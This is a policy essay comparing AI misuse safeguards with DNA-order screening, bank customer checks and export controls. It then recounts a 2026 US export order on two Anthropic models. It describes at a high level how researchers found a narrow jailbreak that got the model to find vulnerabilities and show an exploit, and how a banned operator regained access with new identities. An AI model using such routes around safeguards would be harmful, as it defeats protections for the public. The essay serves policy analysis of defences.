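A strict identity check would probably have revealed the users' countries before they asked Claude anything. That would have been enough for a company that doesn't want to serve those countries at all. The check could also have revealed the military institute in the chikungunya case, which Anthropic instead had to find in a grant application.

Verification would have revealed much less about purpose. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, and the venom project had an explicit medical goal. If a university in a permitted country had proposed either project, its staff could probably have confirmed their names, jobs and qualifications. Anthropic would still have had to decide whether the research itself was acceptable.

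Another limit is that an identity check at registration covers only whoever registers, even if the company bans resale and looks for signs of it. In the orthopoxvirus case, the account belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, so checking the account holder would have established nothing about the person who wrote the application.

### What outsiders could judge

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that nobody could determine from the cases whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens already cause disease somewhere in the world, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. Military involvement doesn't prove a weapons purpose either, since the US military also funds research on infectious diseases that threaten its troops.

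Koblentz was similarly cautious about the users' efforts to hide their locations. Secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but scientists might also hide their locations just to get the best tools for their research and careers. An anonymous expert told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the same help that their American and European colleagues already get.

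Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, was more alarmed. He told Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that the report contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic didn't go that far. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, but was concerned that a military institution was doing such work.

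Koblentz would want to see a researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and any separate evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Outsiders can't look these up, because Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries. It had a good reason, since naming scientists who may be innocent could endanger them, but readers have to rely on Anthropic's account. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who complained that the company's claims can't be verified. The complaint is fair as far as the public is concerned, although Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate.

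NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the report in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* for its transparency and for replacing hypothetical arguments with evidence from real use. Both reactions can be right, because an incomplete account is more useful than silence but doesn't let anyone calculate how often Anthropic's suspicions are correct. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens for *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (2026) that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. A government reviewer could perhaps also examine cases like these without publishing the names.

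### The trusted insider

An insider who would pass every check is a harder problem. In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI and the Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters and acted alone.

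Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years. If he had applied to an access programme of the kind that AI companies now run, he could have shown a real name, a respected employer, rare expertise and an excellent reason to ask about anthrax. If the FBI was right that he carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, he was also the kind of person such a programme needs to keep out.

Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors brought charges, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's claim that the spores came from a flask in Ivins's care, but that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish their source. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that anyone could have prepared the spores in the laboratory unnoticed. Before suspecting Ivins, investigators had spent years pursuing another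 scientist who had worked there, and the Justice Department cleared him in 2008.

These doubts don't make the case more encouraging for verification. If the FBI was wrong about Ivins, investigators who could search homes, read emails and examine laboratory records picked the wrong person twice. An AI company has far less evidence when it reviews an application.

But attacks like this one are extremely rare among the many thousands of people who have worked with dangerous pathogens. A programme that admitted only such people would probably have a much smaller share of malicious users than one open to everyone, though a malicious user among them could do an unusual amount of damage.

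### How DNA suppliers check their customers

Companies that make DNA to order have faced a similar problem for over 20 years. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces US screening back to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from chemically made DNA. Private groups had developed screening software by the mid-2000s, and suppliers used it voluntarily.

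A DNA supplier can check both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered DNA with "sequences of concern", which are stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The US health department (HHS, 2023) recommended that suppliers verify every customer's identity but investigate an order's legitimacy only when the software finds such a sequence. Tiered access to AI works similarly, using a classifier to determine when the user needs a credential.

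Under US rules introduced in 2024, a customer was legitimate if they had no red flags, belonged to a legitimate institution and had a legitimate need for the material, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). The question of need comes closest to purpose. But a supplier can only judge whether the stated need is plausible, and a vaccine laboratory's need for viral DNA would be plausible even if one of its staff intended another use.

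On 5 November 2026, the US government replaced the 2024 rules with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
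- Suppliers and approved screening services must report suspicious orders to the authorities.
- Violations can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years without eligibility for more.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) notes that many suppliers already screen voluntarily and that free software is available. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for checks that its competitors skip. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier.

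Scientists interviewed about the new US policy on synthetic DNA generally saw it as progress, according to a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to make misuse harder but thought a determined buyer might still get around it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and that biologists have other ways of altering DNA.

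Rules also don't show what suppliers do in practice. In a test that Esvelt's laboratory reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that effective screening should have stopped. The test preceded the new policy, which requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, to test suppliers as well as screening software. The software seems to be improving. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) found that two of four recently updated programs robustly detected sequences that AI had altered, and that further upgrades improved the other two.

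Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate customers can still buy DNA cheaply and easily. Even if the industry meets both targets, a persistent buyer might find a lax supplier, so Monrad and colleagues also want it to be hard for attackers to find out which suppliers are lax.

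DNA suppliers have some advantages over AI companies. They send a physical product to an address, and they know which sequence they made. An AI company may know only that somebody using an approved account received an explanation, which that person can copy and pass on in seconds.

### What banks get for their money

Banks have much more experience checking customers. "Know your customer" rules require them to establish who their clients are and watch for suspicious transactions. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, estimated that financial institutions worldwide spent about $206 billion in 2023 complying with rules against financial crime, only part of it on identity checks.

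The direct results look poor for what the rules cost. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. But seizures don't measure how many criminals the rules deter or how much more criminals must spend to hide their money, so the true benefit could be much larger, though nobody knows by how much.

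The hijackers of 11 September 2001 had opened American bank accounts in their own names, using their passports. Identifying them didn't reveal what they planned, but the account records later helped investigators reconstruct how the plot was financed.

### Verification without reading minds

Supporters of verification can reply that it could make AI misuse riskier for the user, even if the company never learns anyone's intentions. Similarly, a driving licence lets the police identify drivers and courts disqualify them, though it doesn't show that its holder will never drive into a crowd.

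Part of the benefit of verifying customers is deterrence. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed by life scientists, technologists and national security experts, calls for mandatory DNA screening and record-keeping, and argues that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know it can be traced. This is plausible for a student or employee who fears prison, but less so for a scientist whose own government ordered the research, since the local police would protect that scientist even if an American company's records revealed the misuse.

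Verification also makes bans easier to enforce. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform in the chikungunya case, the operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform from subscriptions registered to new identities. The bans didn't last because new identities were easy to get. If every account required a confirmed person and an employer willing to vouch for them, the operator would have needed a new person and employer each time. It could still have recruited them or used stolen accounts, but probably not within days.

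Repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice something wrong. Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance of catching each harmful project an approved user brings to the model. The user has an 80% chance of completing one project unnoticed, but only about an 11% chance of completing all ten if they attempt ten. As with account reviews, these extra chances help less against someone who needs only one answer.

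Under the new DNA policy, one researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. A university that could lose its funding has a reason to supervise its staff, and it usually knows far more about their work than any supplier. AI companies could copy this by making institutions answerable for the people they sponsor. This would work best for universities and drug companies that want to obey the rules, but it wouldn't help when the institution itself is running the weapons programme, because the people vouching for the researcher would have ordered the work.

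## What export controls on dual-use goods have shown

Governments have controlled exports of goods that both civilian and military customers want for more than 70 years, and they were checking buyers and their purposes long before AI companies existed. Many of these goods cannot be sorted into harmless and harmful items. Supporters of customer verification can cite this record as a precedent for judging the user along with the request, while critics can point to many goods that reached the wrong people anyway.

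### Lists, buyers and purposes

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar's 42 member states agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each government decides for itself which exports to allow. Changing the lists requires every member's consent, including Russia's. After Russia objected to several proposals in 2022 and 2023, some members introduced the controls on their own.

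Governments usually combine lists with other kinds of control:

| Control | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Item list** | Goods, software or know-how that meet a technical description | Machine tools above a certain precision |
| **Destination control** | Exports to particular countries | Most dual-use electronics for Russia |
| **End-user control** | Exports to particular buyers | Companies on the US "Entity List" |
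| **End-use control** | Exports for particular purposes | Anything meant for making missiles |
| **Catch-all clause** | Unlisted items that the exporter knows, or the government warns, may serve a forbidden purpose | An ordinary pump for a chemical weapons plant |

A licence is government permission to export something that these controls would otherwise block. The catch-all clause covers items that are not on the list, but it works only if somebody knows or suspects what the buyer intends.

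### How a machine tool gets a licence

A computer-controlled milling machine that moves along five axes can cut hip implants, and it can also cut missile parts. An American company that wants to sell one abroad goes through roughly these steps:

1. The company compares the machine's axes and precision with the US control list.
2. It checks whether machines of that kind need a licence for the buyer's country.
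3. It screens the buyer against government lists and asks what the machine is for. A suspicious answer can mean that the sale needs a licence even if the first two steps raised no problem.
4. If the sale needs a licence, the company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, and describes the machine, the buyer and the intended use.
5. BIS screens the application against its internal watch lists, and the departments of Defense, Energy and State can review it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better information sharing would strengthen export controls report says*. Officials may visit the buyer first.
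6. BIS refuses the licence or grants it, often with conditions on how the buyer may use the machine.
7. After delivery, officials may visit again to see whether the machine is where it should be.

In the European Union, the exporting country's authority decides whether to allow the export, usually with a signed statement from the buyer saying what the machine is for.

A maker of hip implants in an allied country could probably buy the machine easily, while a missile factory in Russia could not. The machine is the same, so the decision depends on the buyer and the purpose. A refusal-based safeguard performs something like the first step and then has to decide whether to refuse.

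The later steps depend partly on honest answers. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines with control systems from Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms company. The export paperwork described simpler machines. American officials believed the machines actually sold helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

The reviewers don't always work well together either. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, called for them to share information better. BIS had removed some licence conditions without consulting the reviewing departments, and told GAO that these conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

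### Western parts in Russian weapons

The largest recent test of these controls began in February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States, the EU, Japan and other allies banned exports to Russia of goods that its arms industry needs. They later drew up a shared list of 50 high-priority types of goods, including computer chips, bearings and machine tools.

The first results looked good. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) estimates from other countries' trade statistics that the value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half. Direct exports from the countries imposing the controls almost disappeared, and China came to supply about 75% of the total. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) also finds that the EU has largely stopped direct exports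 of the goods Russia's military needs most.

But the same institute, at the Kyiv School of Economics, revised its findings in October 2026 after adding records of individual shipments. According to KSE's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026), Russia's imports of the listed goods in 2023 may have matched or exceeded their pre-war level before falling in 2024. Hong Kong's recorded exports had more than halved, but its actual exports may have roughly doubled. Microelectronics, the category the allies most wanted to restrict, was the only one whose estimated imports consistently exceeded pre-war levels.

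By August 2026, Ukraine had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapon systems, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine uncovers thousands of Western-made parts hidden inside Russian missiles and drones*. Re: Russia's *Sanctions Review* (2024) describes an earlier collection of almost 2,800 parts, of which American companies had made 72% and Chinese companies 4%. Meanwhile, Russia's missile production rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 a month by the end of 2023.

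These counts show that some parts get past the controls, but not how many. Some of the parts counted may have reached Russia before 2022, and investigators find more as they take more weapons apart. Nobody knows how many missiles Russia would have built if it could have bought parts freely.

Most of the parts seem to have passed through intermediaries. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement* summarises an earlier Kyiv study that found almost half of Russia's imports of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 came from companies based in countries that imposed the controls. The goods went through distributors in places such as China, Hong Kong and Turkey. A manufacturer can check its customer carefully and still not know who that customer sells to, much as Anthropic didn't know who was using the reseller's account in the orthopoxvirus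 case.

Buying through intermediaries raises the price Russia pays. A later edition of the tracker, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), estimates that Chinese suppliers charged Russia about four times as much as their other customers in 2025. Across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above the world price for most of the war. At a 50% premium, a fixed budget buys two-thirds as many goods. These estimates depend heavily on the method, but a Bank of Finland study also found that prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other buyers, as reported by The Moscow Times (2025).

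The allies' controls worked less well on machine tools than on most other categories. In the official statistics, machine tools were the only category in which Russia's imports rose, although some of that rise may reflect higher prices. Russia had bought most of its machine tools from countries that now ban the sales, and it switched to Chinese ones, but it still depends on Western technology. *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's missile makers use gear from seven countries* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a list of 30 foreign-made items at Russian arms plants. Seventeen were made outside China, and the Chinese machines used European, Japanese and Taiwanese parts.

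Pressure on intermediaries can work quickly. In 2023, Russia imported roughly $1 million to $10 million a month of certain electronic components and similar goods from India. In July 2024, the US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks about financing such trade. Monthly imports reached $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues credit much of the drop to the threat of US sanctions on the banks. The banks were a better target than the traders because they had more to lose.

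### What auditors found

A government can also check what happens to goods after they arrive. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined 676 such checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that concerned possible diversion to Russia or Belarus. Officers found the buyer complying with the rules in 544 cases (80%) and signs of a violation in 38 (6%). They couldn't complete the other 94 checks (14%), for example because they couldn't find the company.

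BIS is supposed to put companies it can't verify on a watch list, so that their future licence applications get more scrutiny, but it left 15 of the 94 such companies off the list and added another 23 more than a year late. Staff chose which shipments to check by searching millions of records by hand, which one senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". The auditors also concluded that BIS had no real way to measure how much the checks improved compliance.

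Over five years, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) selected 642 of about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after delivery, or roughly one in 14,600. Most of the 9.35 million were presumably ordinary goods, so the share of sensitive exports that officers checked must be higher. But the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that 23 of the 642 checks never took place, and that BIS's managers learned this only from the audit.

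Staffing is part of the problem. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports 247 enforcement posts, which works out to more than 7,000 exports per post each year to China and Hong Kong alone.

Enforcement also varies between European countries. The Brussels Times' *Too late, too narrow* (2026) reports that ambiguous rules and inconsistent customs enforcement create real risks of circumvention. The European auditors call one of these risks "forum-shopping", in which a trader picks the country with the most lenient authorities. Somebody who wants help from an AI model can similarly try several companies in an afternoon.

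### Encryption in the 1990s

Until 1996, the US government classified strong encryption software as a munition, because foreign governments and criminals could use it to hide their messages from American intelligence agencies. Banks, businesses and ordinary internet users needed the same software to protect their data.

For a time, American companies could easily export encryption only if they weakened it. Netscape gave foreign users a version of its early web browser with 40-bit keys, while Americans could have 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995, a French researcher found a key in eight days using about 120 workstations.

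The controls were also hard to apply to something people could copy or print. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for several years and then dropped the case. In 1994, the State Department let people export a book containing encryption source code but not a disk containing the same code, although anyone abroad could type the code in from the book.

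By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. A foreign criminal could use one of those, so the controls mainly hurt American companies and their honest customers. That year, a federal appeals court ruled that the restrictions on publishing source code violated the right to free speech, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

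The US government relented in January 2000 and let companies export most encryption products, with keys of any length, after a single technical review. It kept tighter rules for some foreign governments and for countries under embargo, so it relaxed the controls on products much more than the controls on buyers.

In 2015, long after the controls had ended, researchers found that many websites still supported the weakened encryption, and that attackers could exploit this to read traffic that should have been secure.

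### Intrusion software

In December 2013, Wassenaar's members added "intrusion software" to their lists, meaning software that gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. They wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to governments that abuse human rights. The controls covered both the systems for producing and operating such software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

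Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on knowledge. To report a flaw properly, a researcher often has to explain how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation could count as knowledge for developing intrusion software. A researcher might therefore need a licence to warn a foreign company about its own product. When the US government proposed rules to implement the controls in 2015, Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Critics also said the rules would do little about suppliers in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

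The same year, HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan because it was unsure how to comply with the Japanese version of the rules. The contest awards prizes to researchers who demonstrate flaws, so that manufacturers can fix them.

The US government abandoned its proposal and went back to negotiate. In December 2017, Wassenaar's members exempted technical knowledge that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The American rules that took effect in 2022 go further, allowing most exports of these tools without an individual licence. This exception doesn't cover exports to certain government buyers, or cases where the exporter has reason to know that somebody will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

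This revision is good evidence for judging purpose as well as content, since the original control applied equally to warnings and weapons. But the exemption relies on exporters to judge their own purposes honestly, which is reasonable for an identifiable security company with a lot to lose, but much less so for an anonymous user of an AI model.

### Knowledge that stays in the country

Knowledge can reach a foreign government without crossing a border. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States generally counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A company might need a licence to let a Chinese engineer study the design of a controlled machine tool, even if it needs none for an American colleague.

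In 2008, a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, under the related export controls on military technology. He had given a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from a US Air Force drone project.

If export controls applied to all of science, international laboratories would be nearly impossible to run. The United States therefore exempts fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government should classify such research if it needs to control it for national security. The exemption covers information but not equipment or samples, and it doesn't apply if the researchers have accepted limits on publication.

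US export controls also mostly exempt published information. By this standard, a government would have no reason to control an AI model's answer about viral surface proteins if the answer came from a textbook. The exemptions rest on the assumption that a published fact helps everyone about equally. A model can weaken that assumption by collecting facts from hundreds of papers, explaining them to someone who couldn't have understood the originals, and working out why an experiment failed. Each fact might be exempt even though the combination substantially helps an attacker.

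### How an AI model differs from a machine tool

Some of the difficulty of controlling knowledge carries over to AI models, but it matters a lot who runs the model.

| | Machine tool | Model on the company's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the customer receives** | One machine | Answers | The whole model |
| **Copying it** | Requires a factory | Easy for answers, but not for the model | Easy |
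| **What the supplier sees afterwards** | Little, unless someone visits | Each request, unless it agrees not to keep records | Nothing |
| **Ending the customer's use** | Rarely possible | Immediate for new requests | Impossible |

Customs officers can open a crate of machine tools to count and weigh them, but they can't inspect a model's answer this way, and the customer can forward it to anyone. A large AI company also answers millions of people a day, so it can't review each request the way the US Bureau of Industry and Security and three federal departments review a licence application.

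But a company that hosts its own model has more control over how customers use it than an exporter has over how buyers use its goods. BIS had to send an officer abroad to find out whether a buyer was using a machine as promised, and did so for only a tiny share of exports. An AI company can have a classifier read every request. It can also cut off a customer within minutes, or cut off all of them, as Anthropic did when it suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US export order of June 2026. A supplier usually has no control over a machine after delivery, though some manufacturers fit machine tools with a device that locks them if somebody moves them.

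Cutting off a customer doesn't take back earlier answers. An AI company also sees what a user asks but not what the user does next, whereas an inspector who visits a factory can see what the machine is making.

Open-weight models are much more like the encryption software of the 1990s, because nobody can recall the copies and there is no sale at which to check the buyer.

### Whether buyer checks are a proven answer

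Governments have chosen to control dual-use goods by checking the buyer and the purpose, as people who call these checks the proven answer say. No major exporting country bans all sales of machine tools or judges a sale only by what the machine can do. The checks have also nearly ended direct sales to Russia and made many goods more expensive.

The evidence that export controls work falls short of proof. The agency that runs the American checks can't measure how much they help, and the best estimates of Russia's imports changed substantially within six months. The benefits also depend on the buyer needing a steady supply. A missile factory needs new chips every month, so higher prices and late deliveries reduce what it can make, whereas an attacker who needs one answer from an AI model has to get past a refusal only once.

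Critics have good evidence that the checks leak and burden honest trade. But this doesn't make the checks useless, because a smuggling route that quadruples the price is still an obstacle. The encryption and intrusion-software cases support the critics' claim that controls work worst for knowledge. In both cases, though, much of the knowledge was already public or available from foreign suppliers, and very many honest people needed it. Detailed help with professional virology has far fewer users, and for a while it may be available from only a few companies.

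Wassenaar's criteria for adding an item to its dual-use list help compare the cases. Members have to consider whether buyers can get the item elsewhere, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether they can describe it clearly and objectively. Encryption software was easy to get elsewhere and hard to control. Governments can effectively control the export of a powerful model that stays on a company's servers, but buyers will have an alternative once a comparable open-weight model appears.

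The third criterion is a problem for any dual-use knowledge in an AI model. A government can describe a machine tool by its number of axes and its precision in thousandths of a millimetre, so an exporter can look up whether a particular machine is on the list. Nobody has a similar measure of how much an answer about virology would help an attacker. Even an AI company that checked its customers as thoroughly as an arms exporter would have to decide which answers require the check without such a measure.

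## The June 2026 export order on two AI models

In June 2026, the US government issued an export order to restrict who could use two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls it the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order lasted 18 days.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Before that, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours looking for ways around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Amazon researchers found a narrower weakness, which let them use Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities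 and show how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how the government responded. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called export controls "a last resort". Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and other public models could also find them. A person close to the company said the government had approved Fable 5's release, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

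On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. His main requirement was that the company get a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (NewsTimes, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

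The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

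The other comes from BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, a regulation that defines a "military-intelligence end user" as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. A "military-intelligence end use" is, roughly, developing, making, operating or maintaining military equipment to support such an organisation. Exporters need a licence for any item they know is meant for such a use or user in China, Russia or several other named countries. BIS can also tell a company in writing that particular exports need a licence because the risk of diversion is unacceptable. It reviews the resulting applications with a presumption of denial.

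Commerce has sent "is informed" letters like these fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but those letters concerned specific customers. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls it "without precedent" to use that worry to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Office workers in Canada lost access to the models under a rule written for organisations like the GRU.

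Lawyers also doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote access to cloud software isn't an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce didn't already have that power.

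The government could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable 5's answers to acquire some of its abilities without the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States expressly exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

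Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. US rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helped somebody build such a tool might count as an export, although an answer about cooking wouldn't. Under this theory, the government could justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers, so the order's legality would depend partly on how well the refusals worked. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't identify any dangerous outputs or the controlled items they might help make.

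### The lawsuit and the withdrawal

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act.

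Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The firm said that companies building on American AI would face the same threat until policymakers set clear rules. The court never decided whether access to a model is an export, so Commerce could again claim that it is.

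Commerce had already begun to loosen the order while the suit was pending:

| Date of letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **12 June** | Licence needed for every foreign person | Licence needed for every foreign person |
| **26 June** | No change | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees |
| **30 June** | No licence needed | No licence needed |

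Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. In over 99% of cases, the classifier blocked the technique that the Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

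In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick described the conditions more generally. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

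### Whether the government judged refusals too weak

A natural reading of the order is that the government judged refusals too weak a barrier for a dual-use capability. Refusals were supposed to make Fable 5 safe enough for the public, but once the government learned that somebody had got past them, it restricted Fable 5 as tightly as Mythos 5.

However, Lutnick cited the risk of diversion in his letter without explaining why it required these restrictions. When officials later explained the order, they also criticised how Anthropic had responded to the weakness. One official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If so, a company with equally weak safeguards might have avoided an order by being more cooperative.

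The order also followed a political dispute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier that year, after the company tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Some observers saw the order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by publicizing how dangerous Mythos was.

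Anthropic's tests weaken the case that this particular finding justified a worldwide restriction. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, so no American licence could have kept this level of help from Chinese military intelligence.

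These are the company's own tests, though, and Sacks described the weakness as far more serious. Officials might also have feared that the same technique would work on harder targets, where Fable 5 could do things that other models couldn't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities.

The government's evaluation could help settle this, but Commerce doesn't appear to have published it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also confirmed that the order had gone through no interagency review. Four House members from both parties had asked Lutnick for the technical evidence in a letter dated 18 June, and had asked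 whether the department had held other models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Without those answers, nobody outside the government can tell whether it objected to refusals in general, to Fable 5's refusals or to Anthropic.

Even if the order was an objection to refusals, the objection concerned a jailbreak, which is a separate problem from telling a defender from an intruder. The two problems are connected here because Anthropic had blocked searching for vulnerabilities as a precaution, although security teams do this work every day. Once Fable 5.1 allowed it in September, most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to get was permitted.

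### Whether a better classifier was enough

The order's withdrawal seems to support refusals. Anthropic improved the classifier, and the government then allowed public access to the model again. Lutnick's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, which suggests officials thought the risks had fallen. He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

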